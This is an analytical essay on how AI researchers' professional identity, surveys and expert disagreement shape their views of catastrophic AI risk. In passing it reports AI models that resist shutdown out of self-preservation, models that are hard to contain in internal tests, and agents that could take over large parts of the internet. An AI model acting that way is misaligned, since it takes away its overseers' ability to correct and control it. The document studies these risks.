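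He then signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and began to read more about AI safety. He concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He writes that accepting this was painful because it meant questioning the value of his work and his own sense of value. He had told the BBC that it was hard for people who had built their career and identity "around the idea of bringing something useful". The BBC reported in its headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. He thinks human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

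His essay supports the identity explanation more directly than anything Kehoe or the CFC manufacturers said, but it does not show that pride was the main reason for his earlier view. Someone who thinks machines smarter than people are a century away has little reason to be alarmed by an argument about them. He was presumably about as attached to his work in early 2023 as he had been in 2019. His forecast changed enormously in that time because he had seen what the new models could do, which is what we would expect if he had simply been mistaken.

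Pride better explains why he didn't investigate sooner. He had known Russell's argument for about four years before he began reading seriously about AI safety. That delay counts as dismissal, even though he never ridiculed the warning. But he was also busy, and safety research did not seem urgent to him. He wrote the essay after changing his mind, hoping to persuade colleagues to examine their own motives, so he may have remembered his earlier self as more evasive than he was. He admits that biases probably still affect his thinking.

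Bengio's earlier work may have made it easier for him to change his mind. He had already helped write the Montreal Declaration on the responsible development of AI, so he could criticise his field and still see himself as a scientist who serves the public. He later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

His FAQ also gives a way to see where people disagree. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

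- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The overall risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming that neither affects the chance of the other. Someone who puts every probability at 50% gets a risk of about 19%. Someone who gives A a 20% chance, B and C 10% each and D 90% gets about 0.4%, roughly one-fiftieth as much. Neither set is absurd, and nobody has measurements that would show which is closer to the truth. Bengio did not want to reach his new conclusion, and writes that he would "really like to be convinced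 that we need not worry".

### Hinton's reasons were about computers

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was one of the fellows who had signed their answers to Etzioni's poll seven years earlier. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

His main argument is that digital computers can share knowledge far faster than human brains can. A digital model is a set of numbers, so a company can run many identical copies, have each learn from different data, and combine what they learn by exchanging numbers. Speech, by comparison, carries about 39 bits a second, according to Bengio, who summarises the argument in his essay. On this view, a machine that used only the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because it could learn from much more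 experience.

Hinton also observed that GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person, even though the language models of 2023 had perhaps a trillion connections at most and a human brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that the method used to train them might be better than the brain's way of learning. He had spent much of his career trying to understand how the brain learns, and had assumed that making computers more like brains would improve them.

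Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who is now an emeritus professor at Berkeley, rejects Hinton's argument. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he says Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain works and can copy it in silicon, and he finds no step of that argument credible. But Hinton's point is that digital computers have advantages that brains lack. Companies already train large models by having many machines learn from different data and pooling the results. A stronger objection would be that Hinton's argument does not by itself show that learning more and faster is enough to give a machine power over people.

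Hinton told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. But his reasons for changing his mind concern computation, and whether they are right doesn't depend on how he feels. Age and retirement may have left him freer to state his conclusion, but they cannot explain it, because Kehoe also retired with a secure reputation and went on defending leaded gasoline.

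### Why LeCun did not follow them

LeCun had the same prize and saw the same language models, but interpreted them differently. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to develop "world models" at his startup, AMI Labs. These models are meant to learn how their surroundings work and predict what will happen next. Bengio thought he might soon supply what language models lacked, but LeCun thinks researchers need a different kind of system, so ChatGPT's fluency did not persuade him that human-level AI was near.

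He still held this view in Seoul in October 2026, when he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Those two exceptions matter because AI research is largely mathematics and software. If Amodei is right that AI now does much to improve its successors, it could speed up its own development without understanding the physical world as a toddler does.

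Money does not explain LeCun's view very well. He held it at Facebook and Meta, and kept it after he left. His new company gives him a financial reason to oppose a general slowdown, but he held the view before he founded it. Professional identity explains it somewhat better, since he has spent decades promoting AI as a benefit to humanity. But Bengio and Hinton had done much the same, so attachment to the field cannot explain why only LeCun was unmoved. His attachment to a particular theory of what AI lacks may matter more, though it is hard to distinguish from an honest scientific judgment.

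He also uses boundary work. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic", accused its followers in AI companies of paranoia and called Amodei "deluded". It is fair to ask, as with mirror life, whether a funder has influenced a field's worries, but the answer would not show whether anyone can control the models. Bengio and Hinton also built their careers in ordinary academic research.

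LeCun says he is not worried "at all" about extinction and has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He offers real arguments rather than merely dismissing the risks, but they do not justify so much certainty because they mostly concern what careful engineers could prevent.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, while people kept control of them.

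In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished inventing a new AI method from developing products that use it and getting those products adopted. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a sudden advance in a laboratory need not bring sudden change outside it, and that institutions would have time to respond.

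Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do great harm only if it has access to money, machines or networks, and that people can restrict that access. They recommended established methods from cybersecurity and accident prevention, such as monitoring, audits, automatic shutoffs and giving each program no more permissions than it needs. They preferred to make society more resilient rather than confine powerful AI to a few companies, because confining it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those companies failed.

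The scepticism in "AI as Normal Technology" is a reasoned position rather than a symptom of wounded pride. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained what they expected and made predictions that could fail, including one that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They were also well known for criticising the AI industry's exaggerated claims, so they had little reason to protect its reputation. They may have been professionally attached to being sceptics, but showing that would take separate evidence.

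Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, where a laboratory can immediately use a new model to work on the next one, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Their argument about control also faces a difficulty, because Mills's sources describe models that are difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the Hugging Face attack supports their recommendation that companies restrict what AI systems can reach. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether such restrictions will still work on much more capable models.

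Jordan's scepticism overlaps with theirs. He treats AI as an economic and social technology, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and attributes the Hugging Face attack to bad engineering. He says chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He now works for a French public research institute, so a salary from an AI company does not explain his opinion.

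But he also dismisses people for who they are. Cerf asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. Jordan answered that many young people at such companies are naive 25-year-olds from philosophy or the humanities who do no engineering. That description may fit some of Coxon's colleagues, but it does not fit Coxon. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

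### What people inside the companies believe in late 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, and left the industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc reports that Coxon considered their safety research inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, and thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

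Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend (alignment science), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. His personal judgment was that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is striking that a person responsible for solving the problem should say this about his own employer and continue to work there.

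Senior executives have also become more worried. In September Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He said the recent acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over a large share of the internet's computers. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare their progress by measuring how well their models predict text, as a basis for shared safety standards. He published some of OpenAI's own figures even though they would help competitors see where it stood.

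Two days later Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said they had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

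The sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees may be more likely to speak to a reporter, so the article cannot show what share of employees agree with them. Some employees may also have been worried before they joined, rather than changing their minds because of their work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. This applies less to the recent increase in alarm, because most of the newly alarmed employees presumably took their jobs when they thought the risk was manageable.

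### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

Many of the people building the most powerful AI systems say that AI is dangerous, contrary to what a simple version of the identity explanation predicts. Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound impressive. Jordan thinks the companies also want an excuse to give shareholders when they miss their targets. LeCun, who is just as scornful of the warnings, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan is especially hard to explain as advertising.

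Professional identity may still affect what these people believe about their own part in the danger. Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and keep their self-respect if they believe the world is safer because they are the one building it. Amodei defends this belief about his own work in detail. As a young researcher he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He argues that a careful company can develop safety methods that others adopt, and can attract talented employees, which makes competitors want to copy its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and argues that the overall risk could be lower with Anthropic than without it.

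He grants that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the risk on balance depends on which effect is larger, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to find out. That uncertainty leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning, since concluding that Anthropic has reduced the risk lets its founders keep their work, their income and a good opinion of themselves. The conclusion might still be true, because if one careful company stopped and less careful ones took the lead, matters could get worse.

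Support for rules that bind everyone is some evidence of sincerity, because people who keep building only so that competitors don't overtake them should welcome limits on the whole industry, even expensive ones. In November Amodei proposed legislation with outside testing, evaluators working inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Jordan calls such proposals theatre and says the companies want to control how governments regulate them. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic continue, because he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

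DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs in 1974 and eventually kept it, after measurements showed the harm. Amodei would have to act on weaker evidence, because no one could measure the worst outcome until it was too late to prevent it. He would also have to give up more than the biologists who turned against mirror life, who kept most of their research, because training ever more capable models is Anthropic and OpenAI's main work. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though both believed the danger was serious.

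## Which AI researchers worry least about catastrophe, and does identity explain it?

The AI researchers who worry least about catastrophe tend to be those who have thought little about it and those who doubt that human-level AI is coming. Their employer and seniority make little difference. This does not fit a simple identity explanation, under which the people with the most invested in AI would worry least. But none of the surveys described here measured how much researchers' self-respect depends on their work, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it is also from 2024 or earlier.

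### What the longest series of surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with the first survey. In the summer of 2022, the group wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) answered. In October 2023, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading venues and offered $50 for taking part; 2,778 (15%) answered.

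All of them were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all were also asked one of three more direct questions, without that assumption, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the 2023 answers.

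| What researchers estimated | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses people at every task has extremely bad effects | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |

The probability in the last row is double that for extinction from AI in general, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most researchers probably had no settled number in mind, and it is safest to read their answers as "unlikely, but far from impossible". They also disagreed widely. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 16%, about three times the median, because a minority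 gave very high numbers.

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but their median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second and third surveys. Researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of surpassing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The progress that alarmed Bengio and Hinton led researchers to expect powerful AI sooner, but not to expect worse results from it. These answers can be consistent, because the question assumed that such machines would exist, and when they arrive need not affect whether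 they are dangerous. But anyone who thought that making them safe would take decades should have become more worried.

AI Impacts promised the 2024 results "soon" in its *FAQ*, a reply to critics posted on October 31, 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still compared 241 language models' answers to the general extinction question with those of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

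Opinion has probably moved since then. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them does not show how much opinion changed. Prominent researchers have also become more outspoken. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

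### Why only 3% call extinction their greatest worry

A larger survey seems to contradict these results. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of AI articles to take part, and analysed the answers of 4,260. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the team analysed answers from about 4% of those invited.

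One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) all came up more often. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype".

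Both results can be true because one survey asked for a probability and the other for a single top concern. Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5% chance of extinction and are certain that AI will spread false information. All 100 might name false information as their top concern. The median probability of extinction would then be 5%, even though nobody named extinction as their top concern.

In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of researchers said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, the highest share for any of the 11 possible harms that Grace and colleagues asked about. The two groups of researchers therefore seem to have had fairly similar priorities.

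The 3.4% also leaves out some closely related answers. Of all answers, 4.0% were about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, 2.0% were about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% were about unspecified dangers, and 1.0% were about people losing their power to act. Together with the 3.4%, these make up at most 12% of answers, since an answer could belong to more than one category. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of catastrophes, such as an engineered virus. The answers were so varied that even the most common worry accounted for only about a tenth of them.

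Researchers named other harms more often, which is puzzling because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far worse than most of those harms. Many may have been thinking of disempowerment instead of death, or may care less about distant events. Others may have given a probability without taking it to heart, as Bengio says he did with Russell's argument in 2019. Professional identity could help people avoid taking such a number to heart, but people also often fail to worry about unlikely disasters that have nothing to do with their work.

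### Employer, seniority and country

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among researchers in both industry and universities. Karanam likewise found that about 3% of each group named existential risk. If money made researchers play down the danger, those in industry should show less concern than those in universities.

However, Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers' share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents, so the survey may have missed the most dismissive researchers. None of these surveys separates the few companies that build the most powerful models from other firms. The comparison is also weak evidence about identity, since a professor of machine learning may be as attached to the field as an engineer at Google.

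Employer did matter for one question. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Seniority is a better test of identity, because someone who has worked in a field for 20 years has more to lose if it turns out to be dangerous. In the 2023 survey, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 54% among those with at least 5 years in their current field, 51% among those with at least 10, and 48% among those with at least 20. The identity explanation predicts this pattern, though the pattern is weak.

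Highly cited researchers, however, were about as worried as everyone else, though they presumably have the most reputation at stake. The share was 59% among researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000. Veterans may be less worried because they have seen earlier predictions of human-level AI fail, rather than because of pride. Some of their more worried contemporaries may also have left the field.

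Researchers' estimates of the risk differed more by where they took their first degree than by employer. Those who took it in Asia gave a median 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. They also expected machines to surpass people at every task about 11 years sooner. Nothing suggests that they are less attached to their profession, so their earlier forecasts are a more likely explanation for their higher risk estimates.

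In the UCL survey, respondents' worries also varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. About half agreed that it was, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

People who doubt that AGI is coming have an obvious reason not to fear it. Professional identity could strengthen or weaken that doubt, because a proud researcher might want to believe that the field will reach its greatest goal. Those who believed AGI was coming were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the belief goes with enthusiasm as well as worry.

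None of these surveys compares how much people who build language models worry with how much people in other subfields, such as computer vision, do. The nearest thing is a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, in which 36% of 327 computational linguists thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That survey had no comparison group from another subfield.

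### Are outsiders more worried?

A 2022 forecasting study cited by Grace and colleagues suggests that informed outsiders see less danger from AI than AI experts do, the opposite of what we would expect if identity made insiders dismiss it. Several groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The estimate for AI experts is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%. Still, the superforecasters were the least worried, even though they had no careers in AI to protect.

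In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, while 28% of the British public had said so in a 2023 government survey. The two groups disagreed mostly about the benefits. Over a third of the public saw no way for AI to have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. When asked to choose from a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

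Pride in their work may therefore make AI researchers more hopeful about it without making them overlook its harms. They may also be more hopeful because they know more about what AI can do. The comparison between researchers and the public is rough because the researchers came from about 90 countries and the public from one.

### Do the least worried know least about AI safety?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most were academics. At most about 18 worked in industry, and about 10 were safety researchers, mainly from the fellowship that funded the study.

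Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that people could always switch off an AI that misbehaved. Those who saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and to think that researchers should be concerned.

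The clusters are less separate than they sound. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as staying in operation. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, resists anyone trying to switch it off. Of those surveyed, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Knowing the name may not matter much, because 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation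 and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers may be responsible for much of that correlation, since they know the vocabulary from their job and many presumably chose the job because they were worried. Asked whether the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

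Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since few people read much about a danger they consider imaginary. Professional identity could also cause both, if researchers who find the subject threatening avoid it.

Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including Russell's explanation of the problem, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read.

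If people were unworried only because they did not know the argument, Russell's passage should have moved some of them. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect. A five-minute reading is also a weak test, since Bengio took four years to act on a whole book. Field thinks people may have been defensive, but they may equally have understood the argument and found it unconvincing.

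The much larger AI Impacts survey found the same general pattern. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Those who had thought little about them gave 5%, so they did not consider the danger negligible either. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

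They also report a much larger difference, which is probably an error. One of their tables shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table shows a median answer to the same question of 5% in both groups. If 71% of a group had given more than 10%, its median would be above 10%.

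Field also found a smaller gap in the other direction, with the most concerned people knowing slightly less about machine learning methods than the rest. This slightly supports critics such as Jordan, who complain that the people giving the warnings are not engineers.

### The case against the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would surpass people at every task, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could sound alarming. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI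 would cause extinction.

Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair, but it applies to only one of the four questions about extreme harm. The other three asked directly about extinction without including the assumption, and researchers gave similar or higher answers to them. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, since an estimate of a danger with no stated cause is difficult to check or dispute. Grace replies that people had often said nobody in AI was worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this.

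Another objection is that worried people may be more likely to answer, and this self-selection can greatly change the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median answer of around 50% to a nearly identical question. Many of them had presumably come because they were worried.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also reports that researchers who had thought little about the subject, and so had little reason to seek out the survey, gave the same 5% median as the whole group.

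Dietterich shows that some sceptics did leave after seeing the questions. In the 2023 survey, 492 people opened it and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen only from 58% to about 49%. But about 15,000 other people never opened the survey, and nobody knows what they would have said. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to take part. That comparison cannot show whether non-respondents were less worried than similar people who answered.

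People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. In the forecasting study, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but an effect this large is a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

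Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders, including Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker whose staff prompted the warning about mirror life. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI dislike letting effective altruism set the field's agenda. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying participants to reduce bias. This reply is weaker than the one about non-response, because people who already share a funder's worries don't need an incentive to ask questions that reflect those worries.

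O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL describe existential risks as "long-term and speculative" and argue that asking researchers for forecasts hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate and for not reporting any effort to measure who was missing. Each team emphasised the result that suited its view of AI, but their data conflict much less than their headlines do.

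### The answers that come closest to identity

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of those who answered, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This resembles boundary work, because they were treating worry as a sign that someone does not know the field. But they may have been thinking of people who get their ideas about AI from films, and researchers who as a group put the chance of disaster at 5% are not treating every worry as a mistake.

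Researchers also read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. More than half called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some of the scientists Nathan and Hyams interviewed similarly accepted that a danger needed attention but left it to somebody else. Specialists may also sincerely believe that their own problems are more urgent or easier to make progress on.

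In the UCL survey, nearly a quarter of the worries were about how people would use or rely on AI, which are dangers that arise outside the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", with scientists responsible for research and society for its uses. However, two-thirds of the researchers surveyed thought the makers of an AI system should be accountable for what it does in the world, which they would be unlikely to say if they were trying to protect their profession from blame.

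These answers are evidence against the idea that AI researchers as a group dismiss catastrophic risk to protect their self-respect. Some individuals may still do so, and identity may affect how seriously researchers take a probability they have already accepted. Testing this would require a survey that measures how important being an AI researcher is to respondents' identity, and compares how seriously those with similar forecasts take the risk. A randomly chosen half could also write about something else they are proud of, such as their family, before estimating the danger. If their estimates were higher than the other half's, that would be good evidence that professional pride lowers researchers' estimates.

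## How much does a profession's dismissal tell us about the danger?

When a profession dismisses a warning about its own technology, that is usually weak evidence that the warning is wrong and hardly ever evidence that it is right. People who notice that experts had a motive to dismiss a danger sometimes conclude that the danger must be real. This is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. For example, a chemist may believe a solvent is harmless because he is proud of inventing it, but he may still be right.

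A chemist's motive for calling a solvent safe matters to anyone who has to take his word for it. If he publishes his measurements and other people can repeat them, his pride is irrelevant. But most people cannot test a solvent, so they need to know whether he would have called it safe even if it were dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people give 1,000 warnings about new technologies and that 100 of the hazards are real. The relevant profession either endorses or dismisses each warning. A profession with nothing at stake endorses 80% of the warnings about real hazards and 10% of the rest. A profession whose income or self-respect depends on the technology endorses only 40% of the warnings about real hazards and 2% of the rest.

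| Response | Real hazards | Unreal hazards | Chance that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested profession dismisses | 20 | 810 | 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4% |
| Interested profession dismisses | 60 | 882 | 60 ÷ 942 = 6.4% |
| Disinterested profession sounds the alarm | 80 | 90 | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |
| Interested profession sounds the alarm | 40 | 18 | 40 ÷ 58 = 69% |

A given hazard had a 10% chance of being real before anyone responded. The interested profession's dismissal lowers that to 6.4%, because even this profession is more likely to dismiss an unreal hazard than a real one. But the hazard is still more than twice as likely to be real as it would be if a disinterested profession had dismissed it. An alarm from the interested profession is more convincing than one from the disinterested profession, because the interested profession so rarely raises false alarms.

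These results depend heavily on the assumed rates. An alarm multiplies the odds that a hazard is real by the ratio of the alarm rate for real hazards to the alarm rate for unreal ones. That ratio is 8 for the disinterested profession and 20 for the interested one. The interested profession's alarm is more convincing only because its interest suppresses false alarms more than true ones. If the interest halved both rates, to 40% and 5%, the ratio would again be 8, and its alarm would be as convincing as the disinterested profession's. If it halved only the rate of true alarms, leaving 40% and 10%, the chance that the hazard is real after an alarm would be 31%.

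Self-interest plausibly leads experts to dismiss mostly false alarms, since weak evidence is easier to explain away than strong evidence. That may not hold when an industry also controls the research, as the lead industry did, because real hazards then go unnoticed too. If a profession dismissed every warning, its dismissals would carry no information, and the chance of danger would stay at 10%.

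The chance of danger after a dismissal also depends on how common real hazards are to begin with. If half of the hazards were real, there would still be a 38% chance of danger after the interested profession dismissed one, compared with 18% after the disinterested profession did.

### What histories of ignored warnings leave out

To estimate the real rates for toxicologists or AI researchers, someone would need a list of all the warnings they received, including the forgotten ones. Histories of technology rarely contain such a list. They tend to start from disasters and work back to the people who ignored the warnings, which is called selecting on the outcome.

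In the example, a historian who studied only the 100 real hazards would find that the interested profession had dismissed 60 of them, and might be misled into taking dismissal as a sign of danger. The historian would not see the 882 unreal hazards that the same profession had rightly dismissed.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined radiation, asbestos, CFCs and 11 other well-known hazards to assess whether earlier action could have reduced the harm. Studying known hazards is a good way to learn how warnings fail, but it cannot show how often warnings are right. Leaded gasoline and CFCs have the same limitation as evidence about experts, because both became famous after the warnings about them proved correct.

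The editors had also looked for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to submit examples, but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency later acknowledged the gap and included a chapter on false alarms in its second volume.

### Which alleged false alarms were false?

For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, mostly from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity because it suspected a risk, and later evidence gave scientists "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. For each case they first consulted international scientific panels, then national ones, and turned to individual studies only if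 no panel had reviewed the subject.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy could have created another risk | 6 | Banning nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat |
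| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

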